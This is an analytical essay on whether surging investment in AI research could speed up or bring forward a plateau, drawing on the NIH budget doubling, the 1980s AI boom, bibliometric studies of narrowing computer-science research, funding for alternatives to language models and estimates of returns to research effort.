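Starting in 1998, the United States nearly doubled the annual budget of its National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion in five years. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, this was a 76% increase, compared with 40% over the previous decade. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) uses this increase to study how a sudden rise in funding affects research.

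They found little clear evidence that it raised scientific output. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine's share of the country's scientific articles did not grow, although their share of its basic research budget had. Another study they cite compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one, and found that winning made only a small difference to how much they published.

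This evidence is weaker than it may look. Papers can get better without becoming more numerous, biomedical research often takes more than five years to produce benefits, and nobody knows how many papers would have been published without the doubling. Most scientists believed the doubling had significantly increased the rate of discovery. Freeman and Van Reenen don't rule this out, but they think the money would probably have achieved more if it had arrived gradually.

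Part of their reasoning is that rapid expansion is disproportionately disruptive. Opening five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as opening one. The field also lacked experienced people. During the doubling, the number of postdoctoral researchers in the biological sciences rose by 18%, while the number of scientists leading laboratories hardly changed.

Much of the growth in postdoctoral researchers came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. A single country can expand its research quickly by recruiting from other countries, but AI companies around the world are all hiring at once. They can draw people from other fields, who need time to learn the work.

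Some of the money in any funding surge goes into higher pay instead of more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argues that this is a serious problem for government R&D, because most R&D spending is on salaries and higher wages do little to increase the number of qualified people. Using American survey data, he found that federal R&D spending raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in defence-related jobs such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Companies without government contracts had to pay more too, so public spending displaced some private research.

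Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of R&D policy may be 30–50% too high. If so, a programme that seemed to produce 10% more research actually produced about 7–8% more. That loss is substantial, but much smaller than under GATE's assumption that a 10% rise in spending yields only 3.5% more labour. AI companies also compete for scarce researchers, but salaries are a smaller share of their costs because they spend so much on chips.

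Higher pay doesn't seem to explain most of the disappointing NIH results. The budget still rose by 66% when adjusted by a price index for biomedical research instead of consumer prices. This suggests that what laboratories buy, including labour, became only about 6% more expensive relative to other goods. Slow training, disruption and the difficulty of measuring output probably mattered more.

The trouble got worse when growth stopped, especially for young scientists who had entered the field during the boom. The NIH budget rose by only 3% in 2004 and not at all in 2007, by which time it was worth 6.6% less than in 2004. Meanwhile, the larger workforce was submitting more applications. Experienced researchers won grants on 35% of their applications in 2003 but only 24% in 2006, while the rate for first-time applicants fell from about 21% to 15%.

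This was a limit on funding, with no sign that biomedical ideas had run out. Still, the surge made the later freeze more painful, because it had paid to train people and build laboratories that needed continued funding. Something similar could happen in AI if spending levels off suddenly. The damage might outlast the funding shortage if people who could have developed the next paradigm left the field.

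### The AI boom of the 1980s

The closest precedent is in AI itself. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that could reason logically over large stores of knowledge. It cost roughly ¥54 billion, or about $400 million. The American defence research agency DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. It covered expert systems, computer vision, speech and new hardware, and its demonstration projects included a self-driving military vehicle.

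Expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying rules people had written, attracted much of the commercial money. A medical system, for example, might have a rule linking certain symptoms and test results to a likely infection. Expert systems were one method within symbolic AI, the broader paradigm in which programs manipulate explicit symbols and rules. Companies such as Symbolics sold special computers to run these systems, called Lisp machines after the programming language they used.

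Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, describes what went wrong. Expert systems were brittle, making unpredictable errors in situations their rules didn't cover. Lisp machines were expensive, and cheaper general-purpose workstations could soon do the same work. In 1984 the AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned colleagues that excessive hype would lead to an "AI winter" like the funding cuts of the mid-1970s, and the industry collapsed within three years.

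The collapse shows that the business failed quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the paradigm reached its limits quickly. Cheap workstations would have ruined the makers of Lisp machines even if expert systems had kept improving, because customers could move the same programs to them.

Brittleness is more likely to have been a limit of the method itself. People had to foresee situations and write rules for them, so the systems would have been brittle on any budget. Money probably helped people discover this sooner. A laboratory can show that a system works on the cases its developers had in mind, but businesses that bought these systems soon ran into other cases. Without a commercial boom, a few small research groups might have taken longer to learn how often the rules failed outside the laboratory.

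That is still different from running out of improvements, which would have required rapid progress first. With expert systems, much of the money may only have exposed a weakness that was there from the beginning. The evidence doesn't show how many useful improvements remained, or whether another decade of modest funding would have found them more cheaply. The boom probably brought disappointment forward by some years, but there is no good way to estimate how many.

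The third link of the argument held up better. The next great success came from neural networks, the basis of today's deep learning. They attracted much less money than symbolic AI during the boom, though small groups of researchers kept working on them. In 1986, just before the expert-systems industry collapsed, researchers popularised an effective way to train networks with several layers, but deep learning didn't become the dominant method until after 2012. A successor that worked well on a large scale therefore arrived about 25 years after the collapse, although the field made useful progress in between.

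Neural networks needed far more computing power and data than researchers had in the 1980s, so money flowing to the wrong method doesn't fully explain that wait. If chip density doubled every two years between 1987 and 2012, it rose nearly 6,000-fold. Much larger grants for neural networks in 1987 couldn't have bought all of that progress in advance. Neural networks, the successor to expert systems, therefore depended heavily on the semiconductor industry, which was expanding its own research for other reasons.

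This makes the 1980s a mixed precedent for today. The same kind of delay could happen again if the next paradigm needs hardware or data that doesn't exist yet. But if it could run on the chips AI companies are already buying, present spending would remove one of the obstacles neural networks faced. In November 2024, Sparks cited the earlier winters in warning that another could be coming, but AI models continued to improve over the next two years.

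### Why these cases are weak evidence about AI

Four cases are too few to show how often heavy funding leads to an early plateau, especially since they aren't a random sample. Chips are well documented, and the wartime programme is famous partly because it succeeded. Gross and Sampat list the study of failed crisis programmes as an open question.

Selection also affects the semiconductor study. Bloom and colleagues could only study technologies for which they could match progress with the research behind it, which, as Erdil and colleagues point out, ruled out some interesting ones. The falling price of light would have been a good case, but the improvements came from electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and Bloom and colleagues couldn't add up all the relevant research. Technologies like this, where one method replaces another, would be the best evidence on whether funding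 brings successors sooner, but they are the hardest to include.

None of the cases has a proper comparison either. Nobody can observe the chip industry with flat research spending after 1971, or AI in the 1980s without Strategic Computing. The study of scientists who narrowly won or missed NIH grants comes closest, but it compares individuals. If a scientist misses a grant and another laboratory makes the same discovery a month later, the loss matters to the scientist but hardly affects the field. A grant can also matter more to the field than to its recipient, as when one funded laboratory develops a method that helps hundreds of unfunded ones.

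These programs were also much smaller than today's investment. The Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing together cost about $1.4 billion over a decade. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent that much on buildings and equipment about every 30 hours in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Even if only a small part of their spending supports research, we can learn little from the 1980s about what happens when a field has enough money to try most of its plausible ideas at once.

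Finally, the product did not carry out much of the research in any of these cases. Engineers used computers to design better chips, but in every case people still decided what to investigate and interpreted the results. If AI systems take over a large part of that work, research effort could keep growing after the number of researchers and their budgets level off. The chip industry had to pay for almost all of its additional research effort, and biomedical laboratories had no comparable help when the NIH budget stopped growing.

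## Whether AI research and its funding are narrowing

When a field exhausts its main method, how long it plateaus depends largely on whether investment has also sped up the search for a successor. Nobody can observe that search directly, but publication and funding records show which topics researchers choose and which alternatives investors fund.

The most ambitious study of publication records is an October 2026 preprint by Lu and colleagues, who argue that when researchers crowd onto a winning method, they deplete the variety needed to produce its successor. They analysed 7.18 million English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, along with peer reviews and the careers of 3.7 million researchers.

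### Keywords, careers and peer reviews

Researchers picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each paper's abstract, those that were frequent there but rare in other papers. They then counted how many papers shared each keyword in a given year and calculated a Gini coefficient. This measure of inequality is 0 when every keyword gets equal attention and close to 1 when a few keywords get nearly all of it. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and had risen to 0.33 by 2025. Inequality in citations also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly.

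The keyword result holds with five or fifteen keywords per paper. Computer science also grew a great deal before 2017 without any rise in the coefficient, which suggests that the later rise isn't simply due to popular words having more papers to appear in. Oddly, the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 had no visible effect on the coefficient.

The career data are less striking than they first appear, because many researchers left AI as well as entering it. Lu and colleagues assign each researcher to AI, systems or theory each year, based on where most of that year's papers fall, and count a move whenever the assignment changes. Of 918,862 moves, 53.8% ended in AI. If arrivals and departures had been equal, at most half of all moves could have ended there, so AI had a net gain of at least about 70,000 moves over 36 years.

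"AI" is also a very broad category here, including fuzzy logic, evolutionary algorithms, symbolic reasoning and much of image processing. A database researcher who takes up fuzzy logic therefore counts as moving into AI. Moves within AI, such as abandoning symbolic reasoning for language models, matter more for the crowding argument, but these data don't record them.

Lu and colleagues describe the typical researcher who moves into AI as mid-career and moderately established. The chance of moving peaks at the 82nd percentile of earlier publication output and at an "age" of 31.8, which their supplement defines as years since first publication. The peak therefore comes about three decades into a career, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that late-career researchers don't retool.

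The last of these signs is a drop in peer reviewers' confidence in their own judgements. Across 73,089 reviews, average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, at both AI and non-AI venues. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because many newcomers have become reviewers, AI methods now appear in papers whose reviewers don't know them well, and organisers struggle to find experts.

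The sample also changed over the period. Until 2021, the only venue in it is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the others appear from 2023 onwards, so some of the fall may come from comparing different conferences. Even if the whole fall is real, it suggests an overloaded review system, which could make unfamiliar ideas harder to publish even if there are no fewer of them.

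Lu and colleagues also worry that one remedy for this overload would narrow research. Several conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation of 100 scientists, this rule gave the five most prolific more influence and pulled accepted papers towards their tastes. However, the simulation used work outside an author's expertise as a stand-in for low quality, and its reviewers penalised distance from their own taste 7.5 times as heavily. That setting made some narrowing almost inevitable. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration of how narrowing could happen, not as a prediction.

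### Counting ideas as nouns

The claim that research cycles are getting shorter depends on a different measurement, which treats each noun as an idea with a life of its own:

1. Software extracts the nouns from every title and abstract and reduces them to their basic form, so that "network" and "networks" count as one.
2. A noun is *stable* in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the year after.
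3. A noun is born in the first year it is stable.
4. It dies once it has gone three years in a row without being stable, though it can revive later.
5. The stock of active ideas is every noun that has ever been stable, minus those that are currently dead.

Suppose at least ten papers use a new noun in every year from 2018 to 2021, and fewer than ten do in each later year. The noun counts as born in 2018. Its last stable year is 2020, because no year after 2021 has at least ten papers using it. It counts as dead in 2023.

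On this measure, the share of newborn ideas jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after the transformer in 2017. Each time it then declined. Lu and colleagues divide the record at those two dates and fit an S-curve to the stock of active ideas in each period:

L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

This is the standard S-curve, with steepness r and midpoint t₀, added to n₀, the stock inherited from the previous period. It would level off at n₀ + K. The actual stock falls below the curve near the end of each period, so the model multiplies L(t) by a shrinking factor, e^(−r_d(t − t_d)), from year t_d onwards. If the decline rate r_d were 0.02, the stock would be about 10% below the curve five years after t_d.

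They call the ceiling a "carrying capacity", a term from ecology for the largest population an environment can support. In their account, each breakthrough raised the ceiling. The later decline was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. With large language models, the stock began to bend downwards before it reached the new ceiling, which is why they say the cycle is compressing.

### Whether the cycles are getting shorter

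This is the paper's strongest claim and its least secure. The fitted curve has six adjustable numbers (n₀, K, r, t₀, r_d and t_d), but there are only six yearly observations from 2012 to 2017. A curve that flexible can follow almost any gentle rise and fall, so a good fit is weak evidence that the field had a ceiling. The period after 2017 has only a couple more observations.

The choice of dates also affects how soon each curve saturates. The first period runs from 1990 to 2012 and the second from 2012 to 2017, and any curve that has to rise and level off within five years will saturate sooner than one that has more than two decades. The decline rate must also be positive by definition, so the model can fit a fall at the end of a period but not a late acceleration.

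The paper doesn't give the three values of r_d or their uncertainty, which are needed to judge whether the declines got steeper. Its methods also describe no separate fit for large language models, which fall within the period after 2017. The claim that language-model research is running out of ideas even sooner therefore comes from looking at the end of the transformer period.

The data are weakest at that end. The papers come from a snapshot taken in December 2025, so no noun can yet count as stable in 2025, which requires ten papers to use it in 2026 as well. If the count runs to 2025, the final year has deaths but no births, and the stock bends downwards for that reason alone. Any papers from late 2025 that were not yet in the database would also lower the number of births in 2024. These problems support Lu and colleagues' caution about the years after 2022.

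Nouns are also only a rough measure of ideas. "Transformer" and "attention" were ordinary words long before 2017, so the most important architecture of the decade may not have registered as a new idea under its own name. *Study of 7.2 million papers*, an unsigned newsletter article (Popular AI, 2026), adds that a fashionable term can spread without representing any discovery. Lu and colleagues find the same pattern when they count noun phrases instead of single nouns, which helps with compound terms such as "language model", but counting phrases still doesn't show whether the papers that use a new phrase have made any progress.

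One of their results even suggests that AI was not running short of ideas. AI gained more new ideas from each wave than the rest of computer science did, and lost fewer old ones. The rate of new ideas fell below its pre-2012 level only in the other fields. AI therefore seems to have drawn attention away from those fields, which might well delay a successor that needed their ideas.

To check whether the cycle occurs only in computer science, Lu and colleagues applied the same measure to structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They found one rise and fall in new ideas around cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, and a smaller one after AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Because cryo-electron microscopy came out of academic laboratories, they take its cycle as evidence that corporate sponsorship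 isn't necessary. If they are right, the link between the cycle and heavy investment is also weaker, since the same pattern would appear without it.

AlphaFold added relatively few new nouns but caused a strong rise in active ones, apparently because it revived research on old, dormant problems. This offers some reassurance about successors to current methods, since an idea that has disappeared from papers is not necessarily lost to the field.

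### Other measures of narrowing

Evans, one of the senior researchers on the preprint, and Johan Chu had already argued that a field's size can slow its progress. Their 2021 paper, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers. According to an immunologist's essay, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, it found that as a field produces more research, new papers have less impact and the accepted body of work becomes harder to challenge. Readers with too many papers to follow tend to stick to the famous ones.

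AI has grown in the way this argument describes. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly all the growth in computer-science papers since 2010 to an increase in the number of authors, with little change in how much the average author writes. But AI also looks like an exception to the argument, because the transformer took over a field that was already large and growing fast. Preprints, shared code and public benchmarks may make it easier to show that a new method works in AI than in immunology.

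The concern about AI in particular goes back to *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020). They used a statistical model to sort AI papers on the preprint repository arXiv into 557 topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread and how different the topics were. On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, so deep learning seems to have made AI research more varied for about five years. Their data end in August 2020, before the boom in language models.

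They also found that papers involving companies were less diverse than the rest. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, advertising and recommendation systems, and software for graphics chips. They did relatively little on symbolic methods, evolutionary algorithms or health. However, when the researchers compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each published, most of the estimated differences between companies and other institutions were too uncertain to rely on. Some leading universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, appeared to be among the narrowest organisations in the data, alongside Google and Microsoft.

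The most recent evidence covers the language-model years. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers in five disciplines, including about 440,000 in computer science. They measured topic diversity as the average Jensen–Shannon distance between random pairs of papers from each year. This distance is 0 if two papers use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they share no words.

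In mathematics and physics it barely changed. In computer science it fell almost in a straight line from 2015 to 2025, which Bekkerman and colleagues attribute to the field gathering around deep learning and later generative AI. Here are the yearly changes for computer science:

| What they compared | 2015–2022 | After 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All words | −0.0033 | −0.0025 |
| Scientific terms only | −0.0019 | −0.0011 |

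The slowdown is statistically significant for scientific terms but not for all words, and neither measure shows an acceleration. Lu and colleagues argue that stronger breakthroughs capture attention more completely. If so, computer-science papers should have become similar more quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Three years is a short time to judge by, but the slowdown counts somewhat against their argument.

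Part of the decline may reflect changes in papers' wording and format rather than their topics. Bekkerman and colleagues also found an apparent fall in diversity in the health and life sciences, but most of it disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles. They didn't do the same for computer science, where the share of papers with one standard seven-section layout rose from 1% to 19%. Papers there also got longer, which probably gives any two of them more words in common.

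Klinger and colleagues found that diversity within AI research rose until 2017, while Bekkerman and colleagues found that diversity across all of computer science fell from 2015. Both findings can be true. If AI takes up a larger share of computer science, two randomly chosen papers are more likely to both be about AI, so the average distance between papers can fall even if AI itself is becoming more varied. Lu and colleagues' keyword measure also covers the whole discipline. There is fairly good evidence that computer science has narrowed, but much less that AI itself has, and most of that predates 2021.

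Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for a decline in disruptive AI research, meaning papers after which research takes a different direction. The study covered 36,113 submissions to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 and used citations to estimate how far the work that followed each paper departed from the work that paper built on. Huang calls the trend essentially flat, which is a little generous, because the average fell from a high of 0.823 in 2017 to a low of 0.747 in 2024. That drop is more than half the typical spread between papers in a single year. But recent papers have had less time to attract citations, so it is hard to tell whether anything really changed.

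Huang also found that reviewers' scores had almost no relation to how disruptive a paper turned out to be, and that accepted and rejected papers were equally disruptive on average. Reviewers don't seem to be filtering out unusual work, as some fear, but they don't recognise it either. When researchers can't predict which ideas will matter, they have good reason to keep pursuing many of them.

None of these studies measures funding, but the narrowing was under way by 2017, or by 2015 on Bekkerman and colleagues' measure. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft more than doubled their capital spending later, between 2023 and 2025, so that increase can't have started the trend. It may have kept the trend going, although the narrowing of computer science slowed slightly over those years. Published papers also leave out much of the research done inside companies. Klinger and colleagues suspected that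 this missing work was mostly applied and would have made company research look even narrower. That may no longer be true, because companies now also withhold their most important methods.

### Convergence as a way of making progress

Research also concentrates on a method when that method succeeds. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn described long periods of "normal science", in which researchers share a framework and work out its consequences in detail. Sharing a framework lets them use the same tools, compare results directly and build on one another's work. A better way of training transformers, for example, is useful to thousands of groups because they all use transformers.

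Research also looks narrower when one general method solves more problems. Machine translation, speech recognition and computer vision each once had their own specialised techniques, but all three now rely largely on the same kinds of neural network. Many technical terms have fallen out of use as a result. Counting nouns makes this look like a loss of ideas, even though researchers gave up the old techniques for something better.

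Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they worry that it may leave the field with too little variety to produce a successor to its present paradigm. A field can keep that variety while exploiting the present paradigm, but only with deliberate effort. Rising capability scores over the same years don't rule this problem out, because they show only that the present paradigm is still productive, and a shortage of successors wouldn't become visible until it stopped being productive.

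The spacing of past breakthroughs is a more relevant check, though a crude one. Lu and colleagues count AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and large language models from about 2022. If the narrowing since 2017 had damaged the search for successors, the second gap should have been longer than the first, but both were about five years. Three events can't establish a trend. All three also belong to deep learning, so they are evidence only about new architectures and recipes within the field, not about how long it would take to replace deep learning itself.

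There is good reason to doubt that researchers will preserve enough variety by themselves. Someone who spends ten years on an unfashionable method alone bears the loss of grants, citations and job offers, but everybody benefits if the method eventually succeeds. Klinger and colleagues review several economic models in which this imbalance leads researchers to crowd onto the leading technology even when society would be better off if some of them kept working on an alternative. They also cite nuclear power, where early military demand favoured the light-water reactor and left civilian operators with a design that suited them less well.

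The right amount of concentration may still be high. The models imply that researchers acting separately will probably explore too little, but not by how much. If the current paradigm has many improvements left, the harm from neglecting alternatives for a few years may be small compared with the gains from developing the paradigm quickly.

### Money for the alternatives

Two prominent researchers have claimed that language models are crowding out other approaches. François Chollet, who created ARC, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by perhaps five to ten years. He blamed the end of open publication at the leading laboratories and said language models had drawn nearly all the available attention and resources. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made a similar complaint, and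 in May 2024 he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models.

Nobody can check Chollet's estimate of five to ten years, since it compares the real world with one in which ChatGPT never appeared. His point about secrecy doesn't depend on crowding, because a field with many approaches would also slow down if its best-equipped laboratories stopped sharing results.

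Investors have since put substantial sums into alternatives. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which develops world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change). The company raised about $1 billion in early 2026. World Labs, led by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, builds models of three-dimensional space. It had raised $230 million by its launch in 2024 and raised about $1 billion more in early 2026. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in April 2025, but it has said too little about its methods for outsiders to tell how far they depart from language models.

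These three companies raised about $4 billion between them in 2025 and 2026, a tenth of the $40 billion that OpenAI agreed to raise in a single round in 2025. The four largest spenders will put about $1.15 trillion into buildings and equipment over the same two years if their guidance for 2026 holds, and $4 billion is about 0.35% of that. This isn't the true share of AI investment going to rival approaches, because the numerator leaves out smaller companies, universities and work on alternatives inside the large laboratories, and the denominator includes some spending unrelated to AI. Even if the true share were ten times higher, rival approaches would receive only a few per cent.

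Funding for alternatives can grow even as their share of the total shrinks. Suppose they receive 5% of a $20 billion field, which is $1 billion. If the field grows to $400 billion and their share drops to 1%, they receive $4 billion. The same can happen with papers. By Huang's figures, ICLR submissions rose about 24-fold, from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. A topic whose share fell by nine-tenths over that period would still have more than doubled its submissions.

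The search for a successor to current methods probably depends more on the absolute amount of funding than on its share of the total. A new idea needs enough researchers and chips to test it properly, regardless of how much everyone else has. In the 1980s, neural networks mainly lacked computing power, which a company with $1 billion can now buy in large quantities.

The share still matters in some ways. Groups working on rival approaches hire from the same pool of people and buy the same chips, so a boom in language models raises their costs. Their work is also compared with language models that keep improving, so an alternative that would have looked impressive in 2022 might look unpromising today, even if it had more room to improve.

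Hardware could skew the competition further. Klinger and colleagues describe "hardware lotteries", in which an idea succeeds partly because suitable machines happen to exist. Deep learning benefited in this way when it turned out to run well on graphics chips developed for video games. Today's chip purchases favour successors to deep learning that can run on the same machines.

Equity funding weakens the problem of shared benefits, because an investor who backs an unfashionable method owns part of the company if it succeeds. But investors also want results within a few years, and they tend to back famous people. LeCun, Li and Sutskever all made their names in deep learning, and world models like those of AMI Labs are themselves neural networks. Most of this money supports alternatives to language models that still use deep learning. Chollet's company Ndea, which he co-founded in early 2025,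 departs further from the mainstream by combining deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains a set of examples. Approaches that abandon neural networks altogether have not attracted comparable funding.

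## Measured returns to added research effort

Researchers have tried to estimate λ (how strongly research responds to effort) and β (how quickly improvements get harder) from historical records. More recently, some have given people and AI systems the same research problem and compared their results relative to cost.

### Estimates from past records

The simplest way to estimate r, the long-run returns to research, is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. This works well only when both have grown steadily for a long time. Erdil and colleagues therefore fit the whole Jones law, with random variation added, to detailed records where they exist.

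Their best data come from the chess program Stockfish. They measured effort as the number of tests run each day on the platform where its developers try out changes, and progress as the fall in computing power needed to play equally well. The best fit gives λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is about 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

Dividing the growth rates gives a very different estimate: Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and research effort by 23%, which would make r about 2.4. The estimates differ because λ is low, so progress depends more on how long people have been working than on how much they have increased their effort. Simple division attributes gains to the increase that steady effort would have produced anyway.

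If 0.825 is right, effort that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish's efficiency growth would then slow even if its testing kept expanding at the same rate. Most estimates of r for AI also come from dividing two growth rates, so they could be too high for the same reason.

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had little more than the total gain over a period. They measured effort by counting the authors of relevant papers. They started from a very wide range of possible values for r, roughly 0.03 to 37, and used the one data point to narrow it:

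| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logical formulas, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |

These intervals are too wide to settle much. Tripling efficiency every year would require computer-vision research effort to grow 3.8-fold a year at the bottom of the interval, but only 1.6-fold at the top. For reinforcement learning, the required growth ranges from about 1.4-fold to 11-fold a year.

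Linear programming is a mature field that improves slowly, but its median r is still about 1 because the number of authors grew by only about 7% a year. Slow growth in effort, rather than a shortage of ideas, could therefore explain much of the slow progress.

None of these estimates can show whether a field is close to a ceiling, because the Jones law doesn't include one. If a field were running out of ideas, r would fall over time, but most of these records are too coarse to show such a decline.

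### Why λ and β are hard to separate

In two hypothetical fields, efficiency triples every year while effort grows 2.4-fold. λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32 in the first field, and λ is 1 and β is 0.8 in the second. Both have an r of 1.25, and their records look identical as long as effort keeps growing at that rate.

The two fields would respond very differently to a change in funding. Tripling effort overnight would speed up research by 55% in the field with the lower λ and by 200% in the other. If effort stopped growing, the pace of research would halve after nearly three years in the lower-λ field and just over one year in the other. To assess the early-plateau argument, we need to know which of these fields AI resembles, and we can't learn that from r.

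Researchers can separate the two exponents only if effort rises and falls independently of the technology. This happened to some extent with Stockfish but rarely happens elsewhere. In the American economy, for example, the correlation between research effort and productivity is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, with a correlation this high, 67 years of data provide only about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. When they refitted the law to 100 random resamplings of the data, six of the fits gave a negative λ, which would mean that extra research slowed growth.

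Even the chess result may not show that effort caused progress. People may put more effort into a program when it looks promising, in which case effort and progress would rise together even if effort had little influence. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside event that affected progress only by changing effort, but they didn't find a suitable one.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

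A single figure for research effort also doesn't show how much of it is compute and how much is skilled labor. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated how much each contributes to deep-learning research. They used 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 for two computer-vision tasks, and inferred the researchers' skill from their publication records. Their estimates imply that a company's deep-learning research in a competitive market would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research.

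This matters because companies can buy computers faster than they can train scientists. In the growth model that Besiroglu and colleagues use, one exponent sets how strongly discovery responds to capital. With their illustrative values for the other exponents, raising this exponent from 0.05 to 0.2 doubles the long-run growth rate of ideas, because faster growth leads to more investment in research equipment.

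The result supports the idea that money can speed up AI research, but a vision model can also score better simply because it is larger and trained for longer. Data on published models therefore don't separate compute that helps researchers find ideas from compute that would improve almost any model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how AI companies respond to prices to try to find out how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If it substitutes easily for researchers, companies should buy so much more of it that its share of their budgets rises. If each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, compute's share should fall. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

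Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether researchers need more experiment compute as final training runs grow, so the same computing purchases could count as either a shrinking or a rapidly growing supply of experiments. Training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the total stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory whose computing power grew at that rate could run roughly a fifth to a third fewer experiments each year than the year before if only near-full-size ones were informative, but more than three times as many if small experiments of constant size were enough.

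A laboratory could test whether researchers and compute complement each other by giving its teams random amounts of each, but the experiment would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The estimates would at least show whether people inside the companies think the two complement each other.

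### How fast algorithms are improving

To calculate r for AI, researchers also need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and published estimates differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect several. For pretraining, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, and Gundlach and colleagues (2025) find different rates for small and large models. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Ho (2026) also include later stages of training.

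The last column below divides each growth rate by the growth rate of effort, assuming that effort triples every year:

| Estimate | Covers | Efficiency growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Pretraining | 1.5x | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | Pretraining | 2.5x | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3x | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All training | 3.5x | 1.1 |
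| Ho | All training | 10x | 2.1 |

The highest value is more than five times the lowest, before allowing for error in the growth of effort. The values differ partly because they cover different parts of training, and a field can improve its later training stages quickly while pretraining improves slowly. But the two estimates for all training still differ by a factor of almost three a year. Companies have disclosed little about the compute behind their models since 2024, so outsiders can't easily tell which estimate is more accurate.

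The difference Gundlach and colleagues find between small and large models may matter more than the average. Some changes save a larger fraction of compute in bigger runs. Suppose a new design reduces the compute a task needs from C to C^0.9. This cuts compute by a factor of 10 for a task that used to take 10^10 units, and by a factor of 100 for one that took 10^20. If training runs grow from the smaller size to the larger, measured efficiency improves by another factor of 10 without any new invention.

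Some of the progress attributed to research may therefore come from building larger models. If compute grew more slowly, measured algorithmic progress would slow too. How much it would slow is uncertain, but the gap between the two rates is large. Over five years, efficiency improves about 98-fold at 2.5-fold a year, but less than eightfold at 1.5-fold a year.

That slowdown would come from a limit on inputs but would look like running out of ideas, because algorithms would improve more slowly while researchers worked as hard as ever. The effect of scale also makes past records a poor guide to λ, because gains that came from larger training runs appear in them as the result of researchers' work.

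### What a 1% improvement costs

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a more direct measurement. Contestants train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, to a fixed level of accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They can change the model's design and training method to reach the target sooner. The record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026. By then, AI agents had contributed four recent records, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

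In July 2026, METR published a study of how much work these records took. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records, which together improved speed by 9.8%. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, then raised the model's estimates because they were too low for the six records. Together, the estimates imply about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

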